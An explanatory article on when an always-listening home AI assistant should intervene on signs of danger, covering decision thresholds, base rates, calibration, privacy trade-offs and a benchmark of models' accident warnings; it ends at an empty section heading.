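# When an always-listening AI assistant should intervene on perceived danger

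## What an always-listening assistant perceives and what it can do

An always-listening assistant is an AI system that interprets sound, and often video, continuously rather than only after someone says a wake word or presses a button. It can be a home speaker with a camera or a device its owner wears. It will sometimes detect signs that a person is in danger when nobody has asked it for anything. An *intervention* is anything it then does unasked, from asking a question aloud to calling an ambulance. The household may switch it off if it intervenes too often, but if it intervenes too rarely, someone who has fallen may lie on the floor until morning. Very few homes have such an assistant yet, so much of the evidence on when to intervene comes from older systems that detect problems, such as hospital monitors, prescribing software and burglar alarms.

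An assistant's microphone may pick up a thud, then a shout, then silence from a kitchen in the next room. Someone may have slipped and hit their head. Two people may be quarrelling, and one of them has thrown a pan or struck the other. The sounds may also have come from a film playing on a tablet. These events sound much alike from the next room, but each calls for a different response.

### Wake words and continuous interpretation

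A smart speaker such as the Amazon Echo keeps its microphone on but listens only for its name, so it is not an always-listening assistant in the sense used here, although people often call it one. *The Privacy Threat From Always-On Microphones Like the Amazon Echo* (Stanley, 2017), written when police in Arkansas sought recordings from a man's Echo, groups the Echo with some televisions and game consoles as "always-on" devices. But as Scientific American's *Your Echo Is Listening* explains, an Echo records and transmits nothing until it hears the word "Alexa". Then a blue light comes on and the request goes to Amazon's computers. Very occasionally the device mistakes other speech for its name and answers with nonsense.

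A small program on the device compares incoming sound with one stored pattern and discards whatever doesn't match. A far larger system on the company's servers works out what the request means, and it normally receives only the request. In the kitchen, the small program would discard the thud, the shout and the silence because none of them matches "Alexa".

This design can still help in an emergency if someone is able to ask. Sophos News' *Your gadget could save your life* describes a four-year-old boy in London whose mother had collapsed unconscious. He unlocked her phone with her thumb and asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for help. Siri dialled 999 and she survived, but the phone would not have called for help if she had been alone.

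An always-listening assistant has to interpret sounds such as a thud. Its designers could run the whole model on the device, which keeps recordings at home and works without the internet, but then the model has to fit on the chip of a speaker or a watch. They could stream everything to servers, where the strongest models run, but that uses bandwidth, costs money and reduces privacy. A likely compromise is a small model on the device that screens for anything odd and sends only those moments to a large model on a server. But the large model never receives what the small one discards, so the system misses any fall too quiet for the small model to flag.

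### What exists in late 2026

Most products on sale act on a spoken request, a button, or a short list of fixed signals such as the sound of a smoke alarm. In *5 Android safety features you probably aren't using*, Cerejo (2026) covers tools such as Emergency SOS and car crash detection, and warns that some of them do nothing until the owner sets them up. Google's phones and watches can also detect a hard fall. Fall and crash detectors intervene without being asked, but each detects only one kind of event, and neither could distinguish a real quarrel from one in a film.

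Google is also working on letting users start an Emergency SOS by voice. On most Android phones, starting one now takes five quick presses of the power button. 石井 (2026) read the code of Google's safety app in September 2026 and concluded, in *Android「緊急 SOS」ハンズフリー発動対応へ【アプリ解析】*, that the new method would still begin with the five presses, after which the user could confirm by saying yes. In *Android could soon let you trigger Emergency SOS without touching your phone*, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) interpreted a later build differently, based on an animation in which someone says "Help" three times and the phone then checks its location, records video and makes an emergency call. The code also contains prompts to say "yes" to continue or "cancel" to stop.

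Google had not released the feature by 1 October, and unfinished code doesn't always reach the public. Mehta and AssembleDebug object to the confirmation step because the feature would place no call for someone who cannot answer, though they accept that a version without it could misfire. In their reading, "Help" said three times is a wake phrase, so a single shout would not trigger the feature.

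OpenAI's planned home speaker looks closer to continuous interpretation, though most public information about it comes from unnamed sources. *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (MacRumors, 2026) relayed a February report that the device would learn about its users and their surroundings. In July, *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) summarised a fuller Bloomberg account, which described a screenless, battery-powered speaker with a camera and other sensors that would also draw on its owner's emails. OpenAI reportedly wants it to become more proactive over time and to anticipate needs. It would also have moving parts, which *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a way to make it seem alive "rather than an object waiting to be addressed".

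It is less clear whether the device would interpret everything all the time. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) mentions lights that come on when it is listening, which would have little use if it always listened. The uses Horne lists include cooking help, music and messages, but not emergencies. Still, a speaker with a camera that offers help before anyone asks will eventually be near a possible accident, such as a thud in a kitchen, and OpenAI will have to decide what it should do.

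The speaker is planned for release in 2027, but Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of extracting confidential hardware information from former Apple employees. OpenAI denies this. At a hearing on 14 October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of that information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Mendes (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, that OpenAI had voluntarily agreed not to use the disputed material while the case continues. Neither step bans the speaker, but the dispute could delay it.

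### The New Mexico call of 2017

The best-known story of a home device calling the police by itself dates from 2017, and it probably didn't happen as first reported. On the night of 2 July, deputies in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, went to a house where a man had allegedly threatened his girlfriend and hit her in the face with a handgun. Her daughter was also there. According to the sheriff's news release, quoted by the Seattle television station KIRO 7, the man asked the woman whether she had called the sheriff's office, and his question prompted "a smart home device known as 'Alexa'" to contact law enforcement. The sheriff credited the technology with helping to save the mother and child. Early retellings, such as Bitdefender's *Smart home virtual assistant calls 911, gets angry boyfriend arrested (updated)*, said the device had mistaken the man's question for a command.

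Amazon replied that this was impossible, according to Fox News' *Amazon says Alexa device could not call 911*: "Alexa calling and messaging does not support 911 calls." ABA Journal's *Amazon disputes report that Alexa called 911 during a domestic assault* reports that a spokeswoman added that whoever received an Alexa call also needed to have Alexa calling set up. When KIRO 7 asked Alexa for help, Alexa recommended using a mobile or landline phone. The sheriff's office then backed away from its account, telling the station it was "unknown" whether anyone had used Alexa, but the woman could be heard on the 911 recording yelling "Alexa, call 911".

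There is a recording of the call, so something placed it, most likely a phone. An academic in interactive media suggested that the Echo could have triggered a call from a phone with "sheriff" among its contacts, and ABA Journal notes that Siri could call 911 at the time. Fox News reports that 911 called back on the woman's mobile, which suggests that the call came from it, but nobody seems to have confirmed this.

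The device either carried out the woman's shouted request or misheard the man's question. Either way, it did not detect that she was in danger, so the case is weak evidence for what an always-listening assistant could achieve, but better evidence of what can go wrong after a call. According to the criminal complaint, the man saw the caller ID when 911 called back, threw the woman to the floor and kicked her at least ten times. An assistant that asked aloud during such a quarrel whether to call the police would create a similar risk.

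Alexa's limit on calling 911 had practical causes. Sound & Vision, a home-electronics magazine, notes that smart speakers have no phone number of their own, so a dispatcher cannot call back, and that they do not report a GPS location, so officers might break down the wrong door. More than 6,000 local centres answer 911 calls, mostly on local and state budgets, and it was unclear who would pay to upgrade them. Digital Trends describes a discontinued accessory that got around the limit by connecting an Echo to a landline. Amazon's later service, Alexa Emergency Assist, connects the caller to a staffed centre instead.

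### From silence to the police

The assistant's options below run roughly from least to most intrusive, with a call to 911 near the end.

| Intervention | In the kitchen | Who gets involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | Nothing happens | Nobody |
| Check-in | The assistant asks "Are you all right?" or starts a countdown that anyone can cancel | People within earshot |
| Warning | It announces a danger, for example that the hob is still on | People within earshot |
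| Action in the home | It cuts the power to the hob, turns on lights or unlocks the front door | The household, and anyone at the door |
| Chosen contact | It messages a daughter or a neighbour | Someone the user picked in advance |
| Monitoring centre | It opens a line to a paid operator, who listens and decides | Strangers under contract |
| Emergency services | It requests an ambulance or a fire crew | A public dispatcher and a crew |
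| Police | It asks for officers | People with the power to enter and arrest |

Each step down the table generally brings in people over whom the user has less control and is harder to take back, but the order is only approximate. Unlocking a front door at midnight exposes a person more than texting their sister does. Silence is the least intrusive option, but the assistant has still listened, perhaps to a guest who never agreed to it. The last two rows are hard to separate in the United States, where ambulance, fire and police share the number 911 and the dispatcher decides whom to send.

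A call to the police can serve two different purposes. *Rescue escalation* means contacting others to help a person who seems to be in danger. *Referral* means telling police, without being asked, about a person who seems to be dangerous. If someone has slipped on the kitchen floor, only rescue is at issue. If a man alone in the room says he will hurt his brother next week, nobody present needs rescue, so only referral is at issue. A violent quarrel raises both, as it did in New Mexico.

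An assistant can call for help and report someone to the authorities in the same phone call, but mistakes in the two affect different people. A mistaken call for help mostly burdens the person it was meant to help, with a fright, a bill or a broken door, while a mistaken report puts an innocent person under suspicion. An assistant may therefore be reliable enough to call an ambulance without being reliable enough to report anyone.

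### Hits, misses and false alarms

If somebody has fallen, intervening in time is a *hit*, and staying silent or speaking up an hour too late is a *miss*. If the noise came from a film, intervening is a *false alarm* and doing nothing is a *correct silence*. A quarrel is harder to score. If nobody gets hurt, intervening in a shouting match could be a hit or a false alarm depending on how the designers define danger, so they have to settle that definition before they can measure how well the assistant performs.

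A few measures follow from these outcomes. *Sensitivity* is the share of real dangers that the system detects. The *false-alarm rate* is how often it alerts when nothing is wrong, and it means little without a unit, since one false alarm per thousand minutes is more than one a day. The *base rate* is how often real danger occurs in the setting. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that turn out to be real dangers, which is what a person who hears the alert most wants to know. If the false-alarm rate is per harmless event, then

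positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

The share of an assistant's alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate of real danger. In a hypothetical example, an assistant hears 10,000 sequences of thud, shout and silence from many kitchens. It detects 90% of the real dangers and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless sequences. If 200 of the sequences are real dangers, it catches 180, misses 20 and raises 490 false alarms, so about 27% of its alerts are correct. If only 20 are real dangers, an assistant with the same detection and false-alarm rates catches 18 and raises 499 false alarms, so only about 3.5% of its alerts are correct.

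The lower base rate is more believable. In a kitchen that produces three such sequences a week, a rate of 200 in 10,000 would mean about three emergencies a year, which is far too many for most homes. A rate of 20 in 10,000 would mean roughly one emergency every three years and about eight false alarms a year.

The household would notice most of those false alarms. Nobody would notice when the assistant was right to stay silent, and a miss may be discovered only when somebody finds the person on the floor. A company that relies on complaints will therefore learn far more about its assistant's false alarms than about its misses.

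## How to calculate an intervention threshold

An assistant that hears a thud and a shout from the kitchen cannot be certain that anyone is hurt. It can at best estimate a probability, and its designers must decide how high that probability has to be before it acts. This cut-off is the *intervention threshold*. A better starting point than adjusting it only in response to complaints is to calculate it from the harm done by intervening needlessly and the harm done by failing to intervene when someone is in danger. Relying on complaints alone would probably push the threshold up until the assistant missed too much real danger.

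### The rule for a single action

Suppose the assistant can only stay silent or send for help. Let *p* be the probability of danger, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the harm that intervening would avert. If the assistant sends help, there is a 1 − p chance that nobody needed it, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it stays silent, there is a chance p that avoidable harm follows, so the expected cost is p × M. Sending help is better when

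p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a needless call does 5 units of harm and a timely one prevents 100, the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 100), or about 4.8%. Doubling both numbers doesn't change the threshold, because it depends only on their ratio. In this example, a missed emergency is as bad as 20 needless calls, so the assistant should call even when it is 95% sure that nothing is wrong.

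M is usually smaller than the harm of the emergency, because help may come too late. If an ambulance would prevent only half of the harm, M falls from 100 to 50 and the threshold rises to 9.1%. With M at 100, the threshold is also 9.1% for someone who minds a needless call twice as much, because F is then 10.

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived it for medicine, where M is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and F is the net harm of treating a healthy one. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns that if the definition of the disease already includes the outcome that treatment should prevent, it is easy to count that outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the harm.

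The same thing could happen with falls. Say an assistant is 60% sure that someone fell, and one fall in five leaves a person needing help. If "danger" means needing help, p is 12% and M is 100, so the assistant should call. If "danger" means any fall, p is 60% and M averages about 20 per fall, which puts the threshold at 20%, so the assistant should also call. But a designer who combines a p of 12% with an M of 20 discounts for harmless falls twice, and the assistant would stay silent because 12% is below the 20% threshold.

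### How much evidence is enough

Engineers worked out a version of this rule for detecting faint signals. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. The best method uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the input if a signal is present divided by its probability if there is only noise.

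Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, gives a short proof that he credits to Fox. Let a correct "yes" earn 1 point and a false "yes" lose W points. Saying yes to an input then adds to the total score the input's probability under signal, minus W times its probability under noise. The total is largest if the observer says yes whenever this difference is positive and no otherwise. The difference is positive exactly when the input's likelihood ratio is above W.

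The right value of W depends on the base rate as well as the costs. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give the formula, which they also credit to Peterson and colleagues. With b for the base rate, it comes to

W = ((1 − b) ÷ b) × (F ÷ M).

This leads to the same decisions as the first rule. The probability at which the assistant should act depends only on F and M, but the strength of evidence it needs also depends on how rare danger is. Suppose F ÷ M is 1/20. If one thud in 100 means danger, the sound the assistant hears has to be about 5 times as likely when there is danger as when there isn't. If one thud in 10,000 means danger, the sound has to be about 500 times as likely.

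Because some harmless thuds sound worse than some dangerous ones, no threshold can eliminate both missed dangers and false alarms. Lowering it reduces the first but increases the second. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammograms. Acting on a 5% probability of cancer might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. Acting on 2% might find 95 cancers but flag 50 healthy women. If 1 woman in 100 has cancer, the lower threshold finds 15 more cancers among 10,000 women and wrongly flags 2,970 more healthy women, or 198 for each extra cancer found. To reduce both mistakes, designers need better evidence, such as a clearer image or, in a kitchen, a camera as well as a microphone.

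### Silence, a question or help

An assistant can also ask whether someone is all right. In the 1990s, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out how to include asking as an option in the calculation, though for a much less serious problem. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment if it was high.

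Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants, then had the program choose the action with the highest expected value. This produces two thresholds, one between staying silent and asking a question, and another between asking and acting. Pauker and Kassirer had earlier found a similar pair of thresholds in medicine, where testing is the middle option between withholding treatment and giving it.

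The costs below are illustrative. No one has measured them for a home assistant.

| Action | Cost if all is well | Cost in danger | Expected cost at p = 0.05% | At p = 10% | At p = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | 0 | 100 | 0.05 | 10 | 50 |
| Check-in | 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Send help | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The check-in has a loss of 10 when the person is in danger, because it delays help and because an injured person may wrongly say "I'm fine". With the check-in available, the probability of danger needed to send help rises from 4.8% to 33%. Between 0.11% and 33%, the assistant checks in first.

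Both thresholds come from applying the single-action rule to neighbouring rows. Compared with silence, a check-in adds 0.1 units of harm if all is well and averts 90 of the 100 units in danger, so the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 90.1, or 0.11%. It is low because a question does little harm when all is well and prevents most of the harm that an ambulance would. Compared with a check-in, sending help adds 4.9 units of harm if all is well but averts only the remaining 10 units in danger, so the threshold is 4.9 ÷ 14.9, or 33%. The threshold for sending help rises because help is now compared with a check-in instead of silence. At a 10% chance of danger, sending help is still better than doing nothing, but a check-in is better than either.

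These thresholds change with the situation. Waking someone at three in the morning might raise the harm of a needless question from 0.1 to 1, and the assistant should then ask only if the probability of danger is above 1.1%. Horvitz also raised the threshold when the user is concentrating, because an unwanted interruption is then more harmful, and lowered it when the user is rushed, because failing to help is then more harmful.

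A violent quarrel changes the calculation more, because a question asked aloud could provoke an attack, as the returned 911 call apparently did in New Mexico. If a check-in during a quarrel adds more than 98 units of danger, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant again chooses only between silence and help, with a threshold of 4.8%. An assistant that used the same pair of thresholds for falls and violence would therefore handle at least one of them badly.

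A safety assistant should also treat an unanswered question differently from LookOut. If the user did not reply, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, on the reasonable assumption that the user was busy. When someone may be unconscious, a safety assistant should treat the lack of an answer as a reason to raise its estimate of the probability of danger.

Recent designs for AI agents keep Horvitz's structure. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats his work as the closest earlier account of when an interruption is worthwhile, and adds options such as monitoring, waiting and escalating. But a designer still has to supply the numbers. *Time and Space* (2026) describes personal agents that remind people of deadlines and interrupt only if the expected value of acting outweighs the downside of interrupting. It does not give a value for either.

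### A year of one-minute judgements

Suppose an assistant judges once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, whether someone is in danger. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 judgements, the household gets about 53 false alarms a year, or about one a week. Suppose also that the home has one real emergency every five years and the assistant detects 95% of them. It then raises an average of 0.19 true alerts a year, so about 0.4% of its alerts are real.

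The chance that an emergency begins in any given minute is about 1 in 2.6 million. An alert is 9,500 times more likely in an emergency than in an ordinary minute, which makes it strong evidence, but it raises the chance of an emergency to only about 1 in 277.

The average alert has a 0.4% chance of being real danger, which is above the 0.11% threshold for a check-in but far below the 4.8% threshold for sending help, let alone 33%. With the illustrative costs, asking after every alert would avert about 17 units of harm a year and burden the household with about 5 units of needless questions. Sending help after every alert would avert 19 units of harm but add about 263 units of needless calls.

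For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 2.8 million judgements, or one every five years. If sending help is justified at a 4.8% chance of real danger, the average alert would meet that threshold with just under four false alarms a year. For check-ins, the limit would be about 171 false alarms a year, or roughly one every other day, though a household would probably stop answering well before reaching it.

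Improving sensitivity would barely change the share of alerts that are real. If the assistant caught every emergency instead of 95% of them, the share would rise from 0.36% to 0.38%. Halving the false alarms would double the share. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows the same pattern for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. In its example, a network produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

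Danger in the home example is about fifty times rarer per judgement than in Axelsson's network. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes a similar problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings can be false even when the detector is sensitive and seldom errs.

Thresholds borrowed from other fields may be far too lenient for a home. Swets and colleagues estimate that the thresholds used in practice are likelihood ratios between about 1/5 and 5. That range makes sense in a clinic where many patients are ill. For an assistant choosing between silence and calling an ambulance in an ordinary minute at home, the formula for W gives about 131,000.

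The 0.4% is an average over all alerts, and individual alerts can be much more likely to be real. A scream, a crash and a voice saying "I can't get up" might indicate danger with 90% probability, while a dropped saucepan indicates almost none. An assistant that only reports "danger" or "no danger" can't convey this difference. If it reports a probability for each event, and those probabilities are accurate, it can call for help at once after the scream and either ask about the saucepan or ignore it.

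### Whether 5% means 5%

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, about 5% of the moments it rates as 5% likely to be dangerous turn out to be dangerous. The threshold rule assumes calibration. If a model estimates 40% when the true probability is 4%, the assistant in the example sends an ambulance when it should have asked a question.

One likely cause of miscalibration is the choice of training data. Real emergencies are rare, so developers often train detectors on data in which danger is much more common than in real life. LookOut's training began with about 500 emails that called for a calendar and 500 that didn't. If a sound detector trained on a similar half-and-half mixture gives a certain thud a 90% probability of danger, that thud is nine times as likely to occur in danger as otherwise. But if only one in 1,000 of the noises the detector picks up in a real kitchen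 means danger, the correct probability for the thud is about 0.9%. An assistant using the uncorrected 90% would call an ambulance when the risk justifies only a question.

Designers can correct for this if they know the base rate in the home, but that rate varies between households. The assistant should assign a higher probability of a fall to a thud in the home of an 85-year-old who has fallen twice this year than to the same thud in the home of a healthy 30-year-old couple. Using age and medical history would improve the estimate, but it would require giving the assistant more private information.

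Large multimodal models can also state a probability directly. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026), from Johns Hopkins University, trains a model to do this for hypotheses about audio and video. A version with 3 billion parameters did as well as or better than untuned models of up to 32 billion, which is encouraging for devices that cannot run a large model. But the new test set for audio and video scores models against probabilities that people assigned to the clips. A model could match those and still misjudge how often such sounds come from a real emergency, because people may guess badly about rare events. How often current models are wrong about danger has to be measured separately.

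Measuring calibration at very low probabilities takes a lot of data. If a model is calibrated, about one in 900 of the moments it rates at 0.11% will be a real danger, so finding even ten real dangers would take about 9,000 such moments with known outcomes. One home would have ten emergencies of any sort in fifty years. A company with 10,000 homes could see 2,000 emergencies in a year, but it would have to find out what happened in each case, including those in which the assistant stayed silent.

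### What another minute is worth

The yearly calculation treats each minute as a separate judgement, but neighbouring minutes are closely related. Someone who falls and cannot get up may lie there for an hour, so one emergency can produce sixty judgements. A war film can set off ten false alarms in an evening. The household might therefore get its 53 false alarms on a few nights, and the assistant could avoid many of them by treating each night's noise as one event. Axelsson made a similar allowance by assuming that an average intrusion affects ten log records.

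Treating related minutes as independent can also make an assistant far too confident. If three independent pieces of evidence are each ten times as likely when there is danger as when there isn't, together they are 1,000 times as likely. But three minutes of shouting from one film are closer to a single piece of evidence, so an assistant that multiplied them would overestimate the odds of danger about a hundredfold. Misses can be related too, because a microphone behind a closed door may fail to pick up a faint call for help in every minute of an hour.

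Waiting often brings better evidence. After a thud, the assistant could listen for half a minute to hear whether anyone moves or speaks. Suppose the probability of danger is 0.5%, and that someone does so in 90% of harmless cases but only 10% of dangerous ones. If the assistant hears someone, the probability of danger falls to about 0.06% and it can stay silent. If it hears nothing, the probability rises to 4.3% and it should ask.

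With the costs from the table, asking immediately has an expected cost of 0.15. Waiting half a minute first has an expected cost of about 0.105, plus any harm from the delay, and avoids nine out of ten needless questions. Waiting is better if the delay does less than about 9 units of harm in a real emergency. That is probably true of a fall but not of choking, so the assistant should have different waiting times for different dangers.

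Waiting helps only if the new evidence could change what the assistant does. If the probability of danger after the thud had been 5%, hearing someone move would lower it only to about 0.6%, which still justifies a question, so the assistant might as well ask at once.

Car designers face the same choice on a shorter timescale. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, explains that an earlier collision warning gives the driver more time to respond but is more often unnecessary, sometimes because the hazard disappears by itself. A home assistant often has minutes rather than a driver's seconds, so it can also ask the person if they are all right and use the answer as evidence of whether they are in danger.

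### Whose costs go into the formula

F and M each combine harms to different people into a single number. If an assistant calls an ambulance to a flat by mistake, the owner may get a bill, a flatmate loses sleep, and someone across town may wait longer for an ambulance. The owner is most likely to benefit from a correct call, while a guest whose voice the assistant analysed bears some of the harm and may get no benefit.

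The company that sets the threshold loses little from a miss that nobody reports. If it loses 5 units from each false alarm and only 10 from each miss, its best threshold is 33%, even though 4.8% would be better for the people in the home. Liability for misses would change those numbers, and so would the way people respond. Each false alarm can make them slower to act on the next one, so the fiftieth may do more harm than the first.

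Some designs factor in the user's likely reaction. *PRISM* (2026), a method for training proactive agents, estimates how likely the user is to need help and how likely they are to accept it. The more certain the need, the less likely acceptance has to be for the agent to step in. This works well for calendar suggestions, but in an emergency, whether someone would accept help is a poor guide to whether they would benefit from it. An unconscious person can't accept anything, and someone whose attacker is in the room may have to refuse help aloud.

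Patients value outcomes differently, so Djulbegovic and colleagues add the patient's own weighting of harms to the formula. A home assistant could similarly use the weighting of the person who sets it up, but that would leave out the values of everyone else within range of the microphone.

### Life and privacy on one scale

A more basic objection is that these harms should not be in the same formula, because a death and an unwanted recording do not seem measurable on the same scale. In the illustrative figures, one missed emergency counts as much as 1,000 needless questions, but many people would say that no number of needless questions would be as bad as a death.

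If safety always came first, the harm of a false alarm would count for nothing against the harm of a missed danger, and the threshold would be zero. The assistant would have to ask every minute whether everyone was all right. If privacy always came first, it would never listen. Almost everyone rejects both extremes and so accepts some trade-off between safety and privacy.

Designers or users can set a threshold directly, without putting a value on any outcome, but the threshold still implies such values. For a single action, a threshold of t treats one miss as equal to (1 − t) ÷ t false alarms, which is 99 false alarms at a threshold of 1% and 9 at 10%. A designer who picks 10% because it sounds cautious has therefore weighed lives against privacy, even if they refused to compare the two. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that decision-makers in health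 care are often unable or unwilling to reveal how many false alarms they treat as equal to one miss, and may not know the number themselves.

Designers sometimes try to avoid the comparison by setting limits. For example, they might have the assistant catch as many emergencies as it can while asking at most one needless question a month. *From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) takes this approach to smart glasses, maximizing their usefulness under fixed caps on privacy risk and social disruption. But a cap still implies a rate of exchange, which is the benefit designers would gain by loosening it slightly. This rate changes whenever the detector improves, even if nobody's values have changed, so a cap chosen for this year's model may not suit next year's.

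The reply is right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't answer people who object to weighing privacy against safety because they think certain decisions belong to the person concerned. Giving privacy a very high weight would not meet their objection. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) builds this principle into its method. It weighs interruption, questioning and loss of privacy against benefits, but keeps authorisation separate, because otherwise a large enough benefit could override a refusal. The agent may ask but may not act if it is unclear whether it has permission to act outside the conversation.

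Following that rule strictly would let some people die who could have been saved, such as a man who collapses before telling the assistant whether it may call anyone. An assistant could avoid many such cases by asking for permission during set-up, when nobody is in danger, and it could ask about the ratio at the same time. Swets and colleagues point out that the calculation needs only the ratio of the harms, so nobody has to put a price on a life or a recording. The assistant can ask how many needless ambulance calls the household would accept to avoid one missed emergency. If the answer is twenty, the threshold for calling without a check-in is 4.8%.

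## How well current models detect danger

An intervention threshold is useful only if the model can tell dangerous scenes from harmless ones. The most direct test of this is *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which showed 740 short video clips to 13 general-purpose AI models and had them decide, moment by moment, whether to warn of an accident. An accident happens in 481 of the clips, and nothing goes wrong in the other 259. The best model gave a well-timed first warning about the right danger in only 20.0% of the dangerous clips and raised a false alarm in about 83% of the safe ones.

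### Warning between the first sign and the accident

The dangerous clips come from driving, daily life, industry and health care. Labels mark the first frame in each clip that shows the danger coming and the frame in which the accident begins. The median gap between the two is 3 seconds, though it is about 12 seconds in clips from smart-home cameras. In one clip, a baby starts to climb a crib rail and falls over it about eight seconds later. In another, a car ahead brakes only 1.5 seconds before a collision with a cyclist.

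Every 0.3 seconds, a model received only the last three seconds of video and its own summary of what came before, and had to decide whether to warn now. Its instructions were to warn only about a concrete risk that was already visible, not about normal traffic or people nearby. In the main results, a warning also had to come at least one second before the accident, to leave time to act.

Zhao and colleagues used four measures of success, each stricter than the one before. The last row of the table gives false alarms on the safe clips.

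| Measure | What counts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any-Det | Any warning at least a second before the accident | 93.6% | 80.2% |
| Any-Hit | Any warning after the first visible sign and at least a second before the accident | 81% | 75% |
| First-Hit | The first warning falls in that period | 30.8% | 28.1% |
| First-Act | The first warning falls in that period and names the right danger | 20.0% | 14.3% |
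| False alarms | At least one warning in a safe clip | 83% | 46.7% |

Scores drop most between Any-Hit and First-Hit. A model that warns repeatedly will usually get one warning in the right place by chance, but people in a home would also hear all the earlier warnings.

Even when the first warning came at the right time, it identified the real danger only 57% of the time on average across the models. In one clip, a car pulled out of a parking space, but the model warned about a bus in the next lane. In another, someone choked at a table, and the model reported only possible "medical distress", which is too vague for anyone nearby to act on. First warnings that came between the first sign of danger and the accident had a median lead of 1.7 seconds, which might be enough for automatic braking but not for a parent in the next room to respond.

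### Why more sensitive models warned too early

Each of the 13 models gave a well-timed first warning in between 9% and 31% of dangerous clips, however readily it warned. Models that gave few warnings missed most accidents. Models that gave many missed fewer, but most of their extra first warnings came before any danger was visible. In the driving clips, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first warning was too early 90% of the time.

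Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models react to how much is happening in a scene rather than to whether it is heading towards harm. That would explain the pattern, because if a busy road is enough to trigger a warning, a more sensitive model will warn at the start of the clip, when the road is already busy.

Models with higher First-Act scores tended to raise false alarms on more of the safe clips, with a correlation of 0.64. This is probably too little evidence for the researchers' interpretation that the models differ mainly in how readily they warn, because with only 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.14 to 0.88. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Claude Opus 4.7 on First-Act, at 14.3%, but raised false alarms on 27% of the safe clips instead of 47%. So some models do separate danger from ordinary activity better than others, though none does it well.

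Some of the early warnings may also have been reasonable, because annotators chose the later frame when it was unclear where a danger began, which shortened the period in which a warning counted. But this can't explain the false alarms on safe clips, because the researchers excluded anything with even a marginal hazard from that set.

### Homes, roads and the hours between accidents

The models did much better with home and surveillance cameras than with dashcams. On home and surveillance clips, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a correctly timed first warning in 56.2% of dangerous clips and a false alarm in 22.7% of safe ones. On dashcam clips, it gave a correctly timed first warning in only 6.2% of dangerous clips and a false alarm in 81.9% of safe ones. This is probably because danger at home tends to look unusual, such as open flames or a stranger at the door at 2:30 in the morning, while the seconds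 before a crash look like ordinary driving.

That comparison covers only the video collections that supplied both dangerous and safe clips. The full daily-life set adds 71 clips of everyday mishaps, which develop faster, and Opus's score drops to 41.3%. On the full driving set, its score rises to 12.4%. The lower daily-life score is probably the better guide to how an assistant would perform in a kitchen, where many accidents look like ordinary cooking until the last two seconds.

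The 22.7% false-alarm rate is per clip, and the clips are short. The safe home and surveillance clips total about two hours, and Opus raised a false alarm in 35 of them, or about 17 clips an hour. With the illustrative costs used earlier to set thresholds, asking after every alert stops being worthwhile at about 171 false alarms a year, which an assistant would reach in ten hours at this rate. A real home is quieter than footage picked for a benchmark, because people sleep and go out, but the average rate would still have to be almost 900 times lower to stay below 171 a year.

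Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. *Speak When You See It* (2026) tested models that coach a person through a task and look for mistakes every five seconds. Qwen3.8-Max, a recent model from Alibaba, raised a false alarm during 52.9% of the steps the person did correctly. Even a modest error rate per check can produce a high error rate per step, and a home assistant that checks all day would have far more chances to raise a false alarm.

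PaSBench-Video has other limits as a guide to how models would perform in homes. About 65% of its clips contain a danger, a far larger share than any household would see. It excludes clips in which the warning sign is a sound, so it doesn't test whether a model would respond to a thud from the next room. An AI video generator made all the health-care and industrial clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top scorer, was also one of two models that screened the candidate clips. A clip was kept only if both models judged its danger visible and predictable, which may have raised Gemini's score.

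### Results from newer models

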